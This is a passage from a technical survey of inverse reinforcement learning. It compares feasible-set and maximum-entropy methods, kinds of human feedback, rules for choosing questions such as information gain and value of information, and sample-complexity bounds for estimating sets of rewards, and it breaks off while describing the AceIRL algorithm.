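The usual alternative is to fit one reward to all the data by maximum likelihood. Kim and colleagues prove that this can produce a badly wrong reward even when their first bound is arbitrarily small. Suppose one person nearly always plays the better of two actions, while many others always play the worse one and admit that their loss may be as large as possible. Because of that admission, their constraints rule out no rewards and leave the feasible set unchanged. A maximum-entropy fit still counts their choices as evidence, however weak, so with enough of these people it rates the worse action higher by almost the whole reward range.

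Their counterexample for ranking methods is less convincing. In it, two demonstrators who mostly play $a_2$ and one who always plays $a_1$ all rank above one who plays $a_3$. Because the rewards must sum to 1, the Bradley-Terry fit assigns all the reward to $a_2$, which appears in more of the winning entries. But the data contain no comparison between $a_1$ and $a_2$, while the feasible-set method is given the information that the first demonstrator is optimal.

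In the grid-world experiment, 20 portals provide shortcuts across a 20-by-20 grid, and each demonstrator knows only some of them. The score is the loss of the truly optimal policy under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

| What the demonstrators know | Method | Loss with 1 demonstrator | Loss with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The $j$-th knows $j$ portals | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
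| The $j$-th knows $j$ portals | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The last two rows matter most because none of the demonstrators in them is close to optimal. These figures are for a single reward from the feasible set, the one that best separates the demonstrators from a deliberately poor baseline policy, so they don't measure how far the whole set has shrunk.

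The same team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on arithmetic problems that require calls to five tools. Each of five demonstrators could use one tool and made dummy calls for the others. The learned model ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The maximum-entropy fit averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing, because it had learned to imitate the demonstrators' mistakes.

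All of this depends on the declared levels being accurate. If a demonstrator claims to be better than they are, the intersection can exclude the target reward. When the levels are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them, starting with loose values and tightening them while monitoring validation performance. This gives up the guarantee that the intersection contains the target reward.

### Demonstrations against comparisons

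A learner may also be able to choose what kind of feedback to ask for. In the three-action example, one demonstration from an optimal expert gives as much information as two comparisons. But a third comparison, between $a_2$ and $a_3$, halves the remaining part of the cube, and no number of further demonstrations in this environment can do that.

Larian and colleagues find the same pattern in larger problems. They study four kinds of feedback from a person who makes no mistakes. Each kind yields linear inequalities on the reward weights. A demonstration yields one inequality for every alternative action in every state it passes through, so a ten-step demonstration with four actions available in each state yields up to 30. A comparison, a correction and an emergency stop yield one each. In a correction, the person improves on the robot's trajectory from the same starting state. An emergency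 stop shows that halting was better than carrying on.

With unlimited data, the feasible set depends only on which inequalities a kind of feedback can produce, not on how many each item gives. Demonstrations only compare the best behaviour with alternatives, and corrections only relate trajectories with the same start. An emergency stop compares a trajectory with a shortened version of itself, so it gives no information about features absent from that trajectory. Comparisons can rank any two trajectories, including two bad ones, so they can produce every inequality that the other three kinds can. The feasible set for comparisons therefore lies inside each of the other three. It is strictly smaller if at least one comparison does not already follow from the other feedback.

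The team measured volumes on one small map with two features, for budgets from 1 to 20 items and 100 random samples each. Demonstrations left the smallest volume at every budget, and made it very small after just one item. Comparisons left a much larger volume at first but came close to demonstrations at 15 to 20 items. Corrections did worse and emergency stops worst, and both levelled off early. So the proven advantage of comparisons applies to unlimited data, and did not appear at these budgets. A whole demonstration and a single comparison each count as one item, although a demonstration usually takes a person more effort.

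No kind of feedback makes up for an environment that lacks the relevant choices. If every route through a building crosses the same length of carpet, no demonstration, comparison or stop in that building can show how strongly the robot should avoid carpet. Larian and colleagues prove in general that if a second environment offers differences in features that the first one doesn't, some reward fits all possible feedback from the first and fails in the second. Across 200 random layouts of a two-by-three grid, optimal demonstrations narrowed the possible rewards to a thin wedge in some layouts and left a large region in others.

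### Covering the inequalities across environments

Their method for choosing environments and feedback together builds on work from 2019 in which Brown and Niekum treated IRL as a teaching problem. A teacher who knows the target reward looks for the smallest set of demonstrations that conveys it to a learner, in a single environment. Larian and colleagues extend this to many environments and all four kinds of feedback:

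1. List every distinct inequality that any available item of feedback could produce in any training environment.
2. Pick the environment that can produce the most inequalities not yet covered, and repeat until the chosen environments cover the whole list.
3. Within those environments, pick the item of feedback that covers the most remaining inequalities, and repeat.

Both rounds are set-cover problems, for which greedy choice is a standard approximation. The team compared the method with random sampling under the same budget on plain grids and on grids with lava to avoid. They generated 50 environments of each kind that shared a reward, and held out ten for testing. On the plain grids, the learned reward had zero regret in the held-out environments for every kind of feedback. On the lava grids, its regret was close to zero, while random sampling left some regret throughout. The method also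 needed fewer environments.

| Feedback | Plain grid, chosen | Plain grid, random | Lava grid, chosen | Lava grid, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Emergency stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

The method uses only modestly fewer environments, so most of the improvement in regret probably comes from which environments and items it picks. Random sampling covered only a small fraction of the inequalities. It even reversed part of the ranking by volume, since on the lava grids the learner learned more from random emergency stops than from random comparisons. People hit the stop button just before the lava, which carries the largest penalty, while two random trajectories seldom differ in whether they touch it.

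Many uses do not require covering the whole list. In task A, for example, the ranking of $a_2$ and $a_3$ is irrelevant. Covering the list also requires a teacher who knows the target reward and can work out in advance which inequalities each item will produce. A learner that asks its own questions has to choose them before it knows the answers.

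## What the next question is worth

Suppose the learner in task B, where the soup has run out, can ask the person one question before it chooses between $a_2$ and $a_3$. It could ask which of the two the person prefers, or how much the person likes soup. It has to choose the question before it hears the answer, so it must judge each question either by averaging over the possible answers or by assuming the least helpful one. Three common methods for doing this do not all rank the two questions the same way.

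### Bits, reward and guarantees

Expected information gain measures how much an answer should reduce the learner's uncertainty about the reward. Uncertainty here means entropy, $H(r) = -\sum_r p(r)\log_2 p(r)$, with an integral instead of a sum if the rewards vary continuously. Let $D$ be the feedback so far, $q$ a question and $y$ an answer. The gain is the present entropy minus the average entropy after the answer, and it can be written in two ways:

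$$\text{EIG}(q) = H(r \mid D) - \sum_y \Pr(y \mid q, D)\,H(r \mid D, q, y) = H(y \mid q, D) - \mathbb{E}_{r \mid D}\big[H(y \mid q, r)\big].$$

The right-hand form is usually easier to compute. It is the entropy (unpredictability) of the answer minus the entropy that would remain if the learner already knew the reward. If the person never makes mistakes, the second term is zero and the gain equals the entropy of the answer.

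The expected value of information (EVOI) measures how much better the learner's decision should become. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, define it as the expected value of the best decision after the answer, minus the value of the best decision now. Returns are linear in the reward, so the learner only needs the mean reward now, $\bar r$, and the mean reward after each answer, $\bar r_y$:

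$$\text{EVOI}(q) = \sum_y \Pr(y \mid q, D)\,\max_\pi J(\pi; \bar r_y) \;-\; \max_\pi J(\pi; \bar r).$$

EVOI is never negative, because the learner can always ignore the answer. It is zero if one policy stays best whatever the person replies. It also equals the average fall in expected regret, so it cannot exceed the learner's present expected regret, which is 0.125 in task B with a uniform prior.

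A learner without probabilities can use the uninformativeness, the smallest worst-case loss $I$ that any choice can guarantee. In an appendix, Lazzati and Metelli propose asking for the feedback that is sure to reduce it most. If $\mathcal{F}_y$ contains the rewards in the feasible set $\mathcal{F}$ that are consistent with answer $y$, the guaranteed fall is

$$I(\mathcal{F}) - \max_y I(\mathcal{F}_y).$$

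(They call the reduction an "information gain", but its unit is loss, not bits.)

The table compares four questions in task B, after an optimal expert has played $a_1$. The prior is uniform over the cube of rewards, and the person makes no mistakes except in the last row.

| Question | Expected information gain | EVOI | Guaranteed fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which quartile of its distribution is $r_1$ in? | 2 bits | 0 | 0 |
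| Is $r_2$ at least 0.5? | 0.90 bits | 0.078 | 0.167 |
| Is $a_2$ or $a_3$ better? | 1 bit | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| The same, with a Bradley-Terry answer ($\beta = 1$) | 0.017 bits | 0.024 | 0 |

The question about soup has four equally likely answers, so it provides two bits of information. But $r_2$ and $r_3$ have equal means after every answer, so the learner never gains a reason to prefer either action. If $r_1$ is in the bottom quartile, below 0.63, the uninformativeness falls from 0.5 to about 0.31. If it is in the top quartile, both $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,0,1)$ are still feasible and the uninformativeness doesn't fall, so the guaranteed fall is zero. Dividing the range into eighths or sixteenths would raise the information gain to three or four bits, but the answer still wouldn't help with this decision.

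Asking whether $a_2$ or $a_3$ is better yields half as many bits but settles the choice. The learner's expected reward rises from 0.375 to 0.5, which removes all its expected regret.

The last row shows a limit of the guarantee. A person who makes Bradley-Terry errors could give either answer under any reward, so one answer never excludes a reward from the feasible set, and the guaranteed fall is zero for every such question. Adding an "I'm not sure" option that people choose 1% of the time, regardless of their reward, also reduces the guaranteed fall to zero, although it lowers EVOI by only 1%.

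### Bits about the wrong thing

Volume removal has the same fault as information gain, because it scores the question about soup above the useful comparison. With a uniform prior and error-free answers, each bit of information halves the feasible volume, so the question about soup is certain to remove 75% of the volume and the comparison only 50%.

Sadigh and colleagues applied volume removal to comparisons of trajectories in 2017. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) describes the method as constructing pairs of trajectories so that the expert's choice removes as many linear rewards as possible. With noisy answers, its best-scoring question can be one that compares a trajectory with itself, which is useless. Information gain correctly scores that question at zero. The answer is a coin toss whether or not the learner knows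 the reward, so its entropy is one bit in both cases and the gain is $1 - 1 = 0$.

Bıyık and colleagues proposed information gain for this purpose in *Asking Easy Questions*. The subtracted term also makes the questions easier for people to answer. If two trajectories are nearly tied under every likely reward, the person will find it hard to choose and the learner will gain little from the answer, so the rule avoids such pairs. But the rule still only favors questions whose answers are informative about the reward as a whole.

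Boutilier, Zemel and Marlin (2003) found in *Active Collaborative Filtering* that the difference matters in practice. Using ratings of 1,003 films by 5,831 people, they let a recommender ask a user to rate one more film before it made a recommendation. They then measured the gap between the user's ratings of the best available film and the recommended one. Questions with the highest EVOI reduced this gap significantly more than random questions did, while questions about the films with the most varied ratings were virtually indistinguishable from random ones. A user's rating of a divisive film is hard to predict, but it may not help to predict which other film they would like.

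Active IRL, in which the learner chooses the states where it wants to see demonstrations, began with a similar rule. Lopes and colleagues proposed in 2009 to query the state where the learner is most uncertain about the expert's action probabilities. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a counterexample with two states and a Boltzmann expert with $\beta = 2$:

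- In one state, the reward for $a_1$ is either 5 or 7, with equal probability, and the reward for $a_2$ is 1.
- In the other state, the reward for each action is 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 otherwise, independently.

In the 5-or-7 state, the two possible rewards are equally likely and imply slightly different probabilities of playing $a_1$, so the rule assigns this state one bit of uncertainty. The 2-or-3 state gets 0.86 bits, because the two actions have equal rewards 82% of the time. The rule therefore selects the 5-or-7 state for the next demonstration, even though the learner already knows the best action there.

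The example shows another weakness if we treat each state as a separate one-step choice. In the 5-or-7 state, the expert plays $a_1$ with probability 0.9997 or 0.999994, and a single demonstration can hardly tell these apart. The demonstration's expected information gain about the reward is about 0.0001 bits there, compared with 0.085 bits in the 2-or-3 state, where its EVOI is 0.069. Information gain therefore ranks the two states correctly, while the uncertainty about action probabilities in the 5-or-7 state includes a full bit that a demonstration will almost never reveal.

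A later rule by Kweon and colleagues (2023) fails more completely. Under this rule, the learner requests whole trajectories, beginning at the state from which the expert's actions are hardest to predict. Bajgar and colleagues tested it on a grid containing a "jail" from which the agent cannot escape. All actions there are equally bad, so a Boltzmann expert picks among them at random, and the learner requests demonstrations from jail forever. As when a trajectory is compared with itself, the randomness in the answers gives the learner no information about the reward.

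### Asking only what the decision needs

A learner can ask simple questions that still bear on the decision. Regan and Boutilier used bound queries, which ask whether a single reward entry is at least $b$. People find it hard to put numbers on rewards, so the learner can pose the question as a standard gamble, a choice between a guaranteed outcome and a lottery.

Each entry starts with an upper and a lower bound, and each question halves the interval for one entry. With a uniform prior over the intervals, every question yields exactly one bit, so information gain can't be used to choose between entries. Regan and Boutilier compared two rules for choosing. The first selects the entry with the widest interval. The second multiplies the width of each interval by how often the minimax-regret policy, or the adversary's rival policy, visits that state-action pair, and selects the entry with the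 largest product. In task B, neither policy plays $a_1$, so the second rule never selects soup and instead selects $r_2$ or $r_3$, as in the second row of the table.

They tested both rules on 20 random environments, each with ten states, five actions and therefore 50 reward entries. The visit-weighted rule reduced the worst-case regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, with 67.8% of the total interval length still left. Halving the widest interval left only 15.6% by the end of the experiment, but regret fell more slowly. The visit-weighted rule therefore produced a better policy even though the learner knew less about the reward overall. Under this rule, the learner asked nothing about most entries and up to eight questions about a few important ones. It found a nearly optimal policy within 50 questions and used the rest to prove that the policy was good.

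In a larger test with 900 state-action pairs, a program allocated computing resources to two servers. The estimated worst-case regret and the true regret fell almost to zero within 200 questions, which covered about 12% of the pairs. The worst-case estimate came from the faster approximation, which can be too low. Both experiments used simulated users who answered every question correctly.

With probabilities, the learner can use information gain and change what the information is about. Lindner and colleagues first considered the identity of the optimal policy. They rejected it because the learner would have to track a distribution over all policies, and because it matters little which of two policies is optimal if their returns are almost equal. Their method instead targets differences in return:

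1. Draw several rewards from the posterior and find an optimal policy for each. These are the candidate policies.
2. Pick the two candidates whose difference in return is most uncertain.
3. Ask the question with the largest expected information gain about that difference.

In one example, a robot collecting food for a person has time for only four moves. It could ask about a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. Two routes might be best, and both pass the cherry while neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn.

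The calculation is simple if the learner's beliefs are Gaussian, since entropy then depends only on variance. Suppose the three rewards in task B are independent, each with variance 1. The difference $r_2 - r_3$ then has variance 2. Learning the exact value of $r_1$ leaves that variance at 2, while learning $r_2$ reduces it to 1. Learning the sum $r_2 + r_3$ also leaves it at 2, even though the sum is informative about both returns. This is why the method targets the difference rather than the two returns separately.

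The learner can still ask about the size of the difference between $a_2$ and $a_3$ when it only needs to know that $a_2$ is better. The method avoids this by drawing new candidates, because every reward drawn from the new posterior then makes $a_2$ optimal and leaves no pair to compare. But drawing new candidates takes a lot of computation, so in their experiments Lindner and colleagues also updated them only at intervals, and a question asked between updates may be unnecessary. In simulations that included driving and robot control, the method performed similarly to earlier methods or better, with significantly fewer questions.

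Bajgar and colleagues apply the same idea to demonstrations, with the aim of finding a policy whose regret is below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Such a policy is called probably approximately correct (PAC), and their rule is PAC-EIG. It takes the learner's current policy and gives every alternative action in every state one of three labels, depending on how much better than the policy's own action it is:

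- "correct" if the alternative is no better,
- "approximately correct" if it is better by less than $\epsilon(1-\gamma)$,
- "not correct" if it is better by at least that much.

The factor $1-\gamma$ is there because losing $\epsilon(1-\gamma)$ at every step adds up to $\epsilon$. The learner requests the demonstration with the largest expected information gain about the labels. In task B with a threshold of 0.1, asking whether $a_2$ or $a_3$ is better yields one bit about the labels. The question about soup yielded two bits about the reward, but it yields only about 0.01 bits about the labels. The gain is above zero because a low $r_1$ makes a small gap between $a_2$ and $a_3$ slightly more likely.

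PAC-EIG also comes with a bound on the expected number of demonstrations, the first for active IRL with a noisy expert. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, it is

$$\frac{4\,h\,k^2(k-1)^3 n}{\delta\,\big(1 - e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\big)^2}, \qquad h \le \log(3)\, n k (k-1).$$

The argument for the bound is that some state always offers a minimum amount of information until the policy is PAC, and the learner's initial uncertainty $h$ is finite. The bound is far too loose to use for planning. For the animal in two rooms, with $\beta = 1$ and $\epsilon = \delta = 0.1$, it is about 590,000 demonstrations.

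The simulations suggest when the target matters. In the grid with the jail, information gain about the reward and information gain about the labels both led to an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 runs. In an eight-by-eight grid where the agent could start anywhere, both performed about as well as an older rule that queries the state with the highest value at risk. The results differed in a ten-by-ten grid with only two starting states, where a version of PAC-EIG that weights each state by how often the policy visits it reached zero regret by the 50th query, ahead of the other rules. The unweighted version did no better than information gain about the reward. So learning about the whole reward wastes few queries if the policy will use most of it, and the advantage in the ten-by-ten grid came from ignoring states that the agent rarely visits.

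### Maximising EVOI directly

These rules approximate EVOI because computing it takes a lot of computation. For each possible answer, the learner has to update its beliefs and find the best decision again. A catalogue of a million products also contains about 500 billion pairs that the learner could ask a user to compare.

Vendrov and colleagues describe a shortcut that Viappiani and Boutilier found in 2010. The learner starts with any comparison, works out which item it would recommend after each answer, and asks the user to compare those items instead. If the user makes no mistakes, the new question is worth at least as much as the old one, because the user picks the best of the new items directly, and this is at least as good as the item the learner would have chosen after the old question. Repeating the step usually leads quickly to a question with a high EVOI. The shortcut also explains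 why comparing $a_2$ with $a_3$ does so well in task B, since these are the two options the learner might choose. Vendrov and colleagues made the search faster still by letting the items' attributes vary continuously, improving the question by gradient ascent and then replacing each imaginary item with the nearest real one.

A robot in the middle of a task has even less time. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) trains Q-functions in advance for a range of possible preferences. While running, the robot keeps a posterior over these preferences and computes the EVOI of questions that ask the person to choose between two actions. It asks the question with the highest EVOI if that value exceeds a threshold, and otherwise continues the task.

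EVOI has to average each action's value over the possible preferences before taking the maximum over actions. The paper describes EVOI in words as the expected improvement in the value of the action the robot takes, but its printed formula takes the maximum under each preference first and then averages, which would make every question worth exactly zero. In task B, for instance, the average of $\max(r_2, r_3)$ is 0.5 before the question and, averaged over the answers, 0.5 after it. The learner cannot obtain that 0.5 without knowing which action is better, so the value before the question is the larger of the two actions' average rewards, 0.375. A robot that used the printed formula would never ask anything, so the experiments presumably followed the description in words.

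The method makes two further approximations. It values an action as if the robot will know the person's preferences from the next step on, which is too optimistic, and it assumes that the robot will ask no more questions, which is too pessimistic. Myers and colleagues argue that these errors partly cancel, because the robot is most overconfident about situations where it will probably stop and ask.

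In a user study, 22 people answered questions from a simulated car on a busy motorway. The study compared this car with one that asked when it was uncertain about the value of its best action and one that asked at random times.

| Measure | EVOI | Uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Repeated questions | 0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| Deviation from the preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
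| "The car asked questions at the important decision points" (out of 7) | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

The uncertain car mostly asked the same question several steps in a row, because the answers did not bring its uncertainty below the threshold. A question that cannot change the car's next action has an EVOI of zero, however uncertain the car is. The study was small, though, and the EVOI car's lead over the uncertain car was statistically significant on only one of the five survey questions, the one in the table.

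### Questions that are only useful together

All these rules choose one question at a time, so EVOI can miss questions that are valuable in combination. Suppose a safe option gives a reward of 0.6, and a risky one gives 1 if two independent conditions both hold and 0 otherwise. Each condition holds with probability $1/2$, and the learner can ask about either.

The risky option is currently worth 0.25 and the safe one 0.6, so the learner picks the safe one. If it asks about one condition, the risky option's value becomes either 0.5 or 0. The safe option is still better in both cases, so the question is worth nothing. If the learner asks about both conditions, there is a one-in-four chance that it finds the risky option is worth 1. Its expected reward is then $0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.6 = 0.7$, so the two questions together are worth 0.1. A learner that looks for the single question with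 the highest EVOI stops without asking either, because each has an EVOI of zero on its own.

EVOI is not submodular. A submodular quantity has diminishing returns, so adding a question to a set never helps more than adding it to part of that set. Here the second question is worth 0 on its own and 0.1 after the first. The guaranteed fall in uninformativeness is not submodular either, since it is 0 for either question alone and 0.24 for both.

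Expected information gain about the reward has diminishing returns if the answers are independent given the reward. The gain from a second question is $H(y_2 \mid y_1) - H(y_2 \mid r)$, and knowing $y_1$ cannot make $y_2$ less predictable on average. A standard theorem guarantees that choosing questions greedily from a list fixed in advance gets at least 63% of the information that the best set of the same size would provide. This is one reason information gain is popular, even though some of the information it gathers is not useful. When questions are chosen for their value to a decision, greedy selection has no performance guarantee in general, as Krause and Guestrin (2009) note in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*.

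Information about which option is best is a useful compromise in this example. The risky option is best with probability $1/4$, so the learner starts with 0.81 bits of uncertainty about which option is best. After one question, the probability is either $1/2$ or 0, and the average uncertainty is 0.5 bits. The learner therefore gains 0.31 bits on average and asks the question, although its EVOI is zero. A question irrelevant to both options would still gain nothing.

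Noisy answers create the same trap in a more ordinary setting. Suppose, as in the case above, that 95% of people prefer $a_2$ to $a_3$ by a full point and the rest prefer $a_3$ by the same amount, and that the person's answers are right 73% of the time ($\beta = 1$). The odds in favour of $a_2$ start at 19 to 1. One answer of "$a_3$" lowers them to 7 to 1, and two lower them to about 2.6 to 1. The learner would still play $a_2$ in both cases, so asking one or two questions is worth nothing. Eleven independent answers are worth 0.032, because the learner can switch to $a_3$ when at least seven of them favour it, which removes most of its expected regret of 0.05.

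The remedy is to evaluate whole plans, which can depend on the answers, instead of single questions. In the example with the risky option, the learner should ask about one condition and stop if it fails, which takes 1.5 questions on average instead of 2. But finding the best plan is very hard in general. Krause and Guestrin give efficient exact algorithms for variables that form a chain, such as one sensor's readings over time. They also prove that choosing the best set of observations is $\text{NP}^{\text{PP}}$-complete for structures that are only slightly more complex. Researchers believe this class is much harder than NP. Even computing the exact value of a given set is intractable in simple models.

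### When to stop asking

Each question takes some of a person's time, which we value at $c$. When the learner can ask only one more question, it should ask the one with the highest EVOI if that EVOI exceeds $c$, and otherwise act. In task B, asking for a comparison of $a_2$ with $a_3$ is worthwhile if $c$ is less than 0.125. If the learner will make the same choice for a hundred meals and doesn't discount later ones, the answer is worth a hundred times as much, or 12.5.

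This rule can stop the learner too early when further questions are possible. In the noisy example, suppose each answer costs 0.002. The first answer has an EVOI of zero, so the learner never asks, although eleven answers together would have an EVOI of 0.032 and cost only 0.022. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) describe the same failure in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, where an agent incurs a cost each time it observes its reward. One more observation rarely changes which action looks best, so a greedy agent assigns observations no value.

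Their alternative estimates how many observations in a row, $\hat m$, it would take to change the agent's mind. The agent keeps paying as long as

$$c\,\hat m \;<\; \alpha \times \text{expected regret of committing now},$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant that the designer sets. In the noisy example, three answers of "$a_3$" would change the learner's choice. They would cost 0.006, well below the expected regret of 0.05, so with $\alpha = 1$ the learner asks. In simulations with 10,000 steps, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it did reasonably well at both moderate and high costs, while some of the others did badly at one or the other.

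The learner can also use expected regret to decide when it is safe to stop asking questions. No plan for further questions can gain more than the learner's current expected regret, and every such plan costs at least $c$, so the learner should stop asking and act once its expected regret is below $c$. If expected regret is above $c$ but no single question is worth its cost, the learner has to evaluate plans of several questions to determine whether to continue.

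Some rewards are never worth observing. Krueger and colleagues point out that every game of chess begins from the same position, so the value of visiting it affects no decision. Their method for larger environments therefore observes each state-action pair a number of times proportional to the value of knowing its reward times the number of episodes left, divided by the cost of an observation.

If a guarantee is needed, the learner can instead stop when its uninformativeness falls below a tolerance, as Regan and Boutilier suggest for worst-case regret. This rule doesn't require specifying how burdensome each question is, but it can take more questions than are needed for a good decision, because the learner also has to rule out unlikely rewards. In Regan and Boutilier's random environments, the rule roughly doubled the number of questions.

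EVOI needs a prior and a penalty for each question, measured in the same units as the reward. The penalty is straightforward to set if the reward is money, but a reward learned from comparisons may have no natural unit. Myers and colleagues chose their threshold by trying values until the robot asked roughly as many questions as they wanted.

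## How much data the estimates need

The measures so far take the expert's policy and the transition probabilities $P$ as known. In practice the learner estimates both by counting how often the expert takes each action and where each action leads. It then uses these estimates to compute a feasible set $\hat{\mathcal{F}}$, which may differ from the true set $\mathcal{F}$. This sampling error adds to the ambiguity that would remain if the learner knew $\mathcal{F}$ exactly.

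### The distance between two sets of rewards

The standard measure of the sampling error is the Hausdorff distance. It takes each reward in one set, finds the nearest reward in the other, and reports the largest of these gaps in either direction:

$$\mathcal{H}_d(\mathcal{F},\hat{\mathcal{F}}) = \max\Big\{\sup_{r\in\mathcal{F}}\,\inf_{\hat r\in\hat{\mathcal{F}}} d(r,\hat r),\;\; \sup_{\hat r\in\hat{\mathcal{F}}}\,\inf_{r\in\mathcal{F}} d(r,\hat r)\Big\}.$$

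Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the first term to recall and the second to precision. The first is small when every true candidate is close to some reward in the estimated set, and the second is small when every reward in the estimated set is close to some true candidate. A learner that put all rewards in $\hat{\mathcal{F}}$ would have perfect recall but would not have ruled out any reward.

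For example, suppose an optimal expert in the three-action example plays $a_1$ 99% of the time and $a_2$ the rest of the time, so $r_1 = r_2 \ge r_3$. A hundred observations have a 37% chance of including no $a_2$. The learner then knows only that $r_1$ is at least as large as the other two. Its set still contains every true candidate, so the first term is 0. But it also contains $(1,0,0)$, whose nearest true candidate in the max norm is $(0.5,0.5,0)$, so the second term is 0.5.

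Sometimes one direction is enough. For imperfect demonstrators, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues bound the second term by the gap they use elsewhere, multiplied by a constant that depends only on the environment. That gap is the most the truly optimal policy could lose under any reward in the estimated set.

The result also depends on the distance $d$ between individual rewards. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) compares the max norm with the largest difference in optimal Q-values and the largest loss from planning with the wrong reward. In a task with $H$ steps, if the max-norm error is at most $\epsilon$, the other two errors are at most proportional to $H\epsilon$. The max norm is therefore a safe choice, but it can require precise reward estimates for states that no sensible policy visits.

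### How errors reach the reward

Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, traced the errors through the form $r(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')] + A(s,a)$. If the learner keeps $V$ and $A$ but replaces $P$ with its estimate $\hat P$, the reward changes by

$$\gamma\,\Big|\sum_{s'}\big(P(s'\mid s,a)-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big)V(s')\Big|.$$

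In the two rooms, $V$ is 1 in the cold room and 2 in the warm one. If the learner's estimate of the probability that a lever leads to the warm room is off by one percentage point, the estimated set contains a reward within $0.5 \times 0.01 \times 1 = 0.005$ of the original for that lever.

If the expert is optimal, the learner needs to know only which actions the expert's policy ever takes, not how often it takes them, because $A$ must be zero for those actions. If the expert is also deterministic, one observation per state removes any error about which actions it takes.

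These results show that the feasible set is continuous, meaning that a small estimation error moves it only a little. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli prove this for rewards between −1 and 1 in tasks with a fixed number of steps, but they also show that it fails under common restrictions on the reward. Suppose that each of two actions leads to one of two states, $s_+$ or $s_-$, and that the reward depends only on the state reached. Action $a_2$ leads to each state with probability $1/2$, and the expert always plays $a_1$. If $a_1$ leads to $s_+$ 50.1% of the time, then $s_+$ must be at least as good as $s_-$. A learner that estimates 49.9% concludes instead that $s_-$ is at least as good as $s_+$. If the true rewards are 1 for $s_+$ and −1 for $s_-$, the nearest pair in the estimated set is $(0,0)$, which is off by 1 in each state. The gap is the same for any error that puts the estimate below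 50%, however small.

When rewards may also depend on the action, the learner can explain the expert's choice with a tiny bonus for $a_1$, and the discontinuity disappears. It also arises if the reward must stay the same at every step, or if the expert's action must beat the alternatives by a fixed margin. In the last case, the estimated set can be empty.

### Bounds for a learner that can sample anywhere

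The easiest setting gives the learner a generative model, which means that it can request the outcome of any action in any state, together with the expert's choice there. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues proved the first sample bound for estimating the feasible set this way. If the learner samples every state-action pair equally often, it needs at most

$$N = \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{\gamma^2 R_{\max}^2\, n k}{(1-\gamma)^2(1-\gamma')^2\,\epsilon^2}\right)$$

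samples. Here $n$ is the number of states, $k$ the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward, and $\epsilon$ the tolerated error in the optimal Q-values. The discount factor is $\gamma$ in the expert's environment and $\gamma'$ in the one where the learner will use the reward. The symbol $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithms. Halving $\epsilon$ takes four times as many samples, while raising both discount factors from 0.9 to 0.99 takes about 12,000 times as many.

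The bound relies on the strong assumption that every reward feasible in the expert's environment is also feasible in the new one. This is false for the rewired cold room, where the optimal behavior under the shaped reward is to pull "cross" forever. Because the bound assumes away this ambiguity, it covers only sampling error.

The same paper proposes an algorithm called TRAVEL, which samples clearly bad actions less often. In a chain of six states with ten actions, it reached near-optimal performance with less than half the samples that uniform sampling needed.

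The 2021 guarantee compares one chosen reward from each set at a time. The Hausdorff distance covers all rewards at once, and Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli show that this is harder. They prove that for any algorithm that achieves a max-norm Hausdorff distance of at most $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, there is an environment in which it needs, on average, at least

$$\mathbb{E}[N] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1024}\,\frac{H^3 n k}{\epsilon^2}\left(\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{1}{\delta} + \frac{n}{5}\right)$$

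samples. (The theorem requires $\delta \le 1/32$, at least nine states, two actions and twelve steps.) With 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this gives

$$\frac{1}{1024}\times\frac{8000 \times 40}{0.01}\times(2.3 + 2) \approx 134{,}000.$$

That bound applies when the transition probabilities can change from step to step. If they stay the same, the learner can pool its samples across steps, so the factor $H^3/1024$ becomes $H^2/512$ and the minimum falls to about 13,000.

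The extra term $n/5$ arises because the estimates must hold for every reward. For a single fixed $V$, the learner only has to estimate the average of $V$ after each action, and the number of samples this takes does not depend on the number of states. To cover the least favourable $V$, it has to estimate the whole distribution over next states.

Uniform sampling matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, so the upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate up to those factors, but they differ in size. For the same numbers, the upper bound is tens of billions of samples, so it is useless for planning an experiment. The growth with $n$ is the main obstacle to estimating whole feasible sets in realistic environments, and *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) addresses it.

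### Exploring an unknown environment

Few learners can sample any state at will. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi study a learner that has to reach a state before learning about it. In their example, an expert recommends the path to a carrot over the path to a treasure. The expert may well prefer the treasure but know that the path to it is nearly impassable, so the learner can't interpret the advice until it has explored the paths.

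Their algorithm, AceIRL, repeats three steps:

1. Compute how uncertain the reward is for each state, action and time step.
2. Find the exploration policy that should most reduce this uncertainty for policies that might still be optimal.
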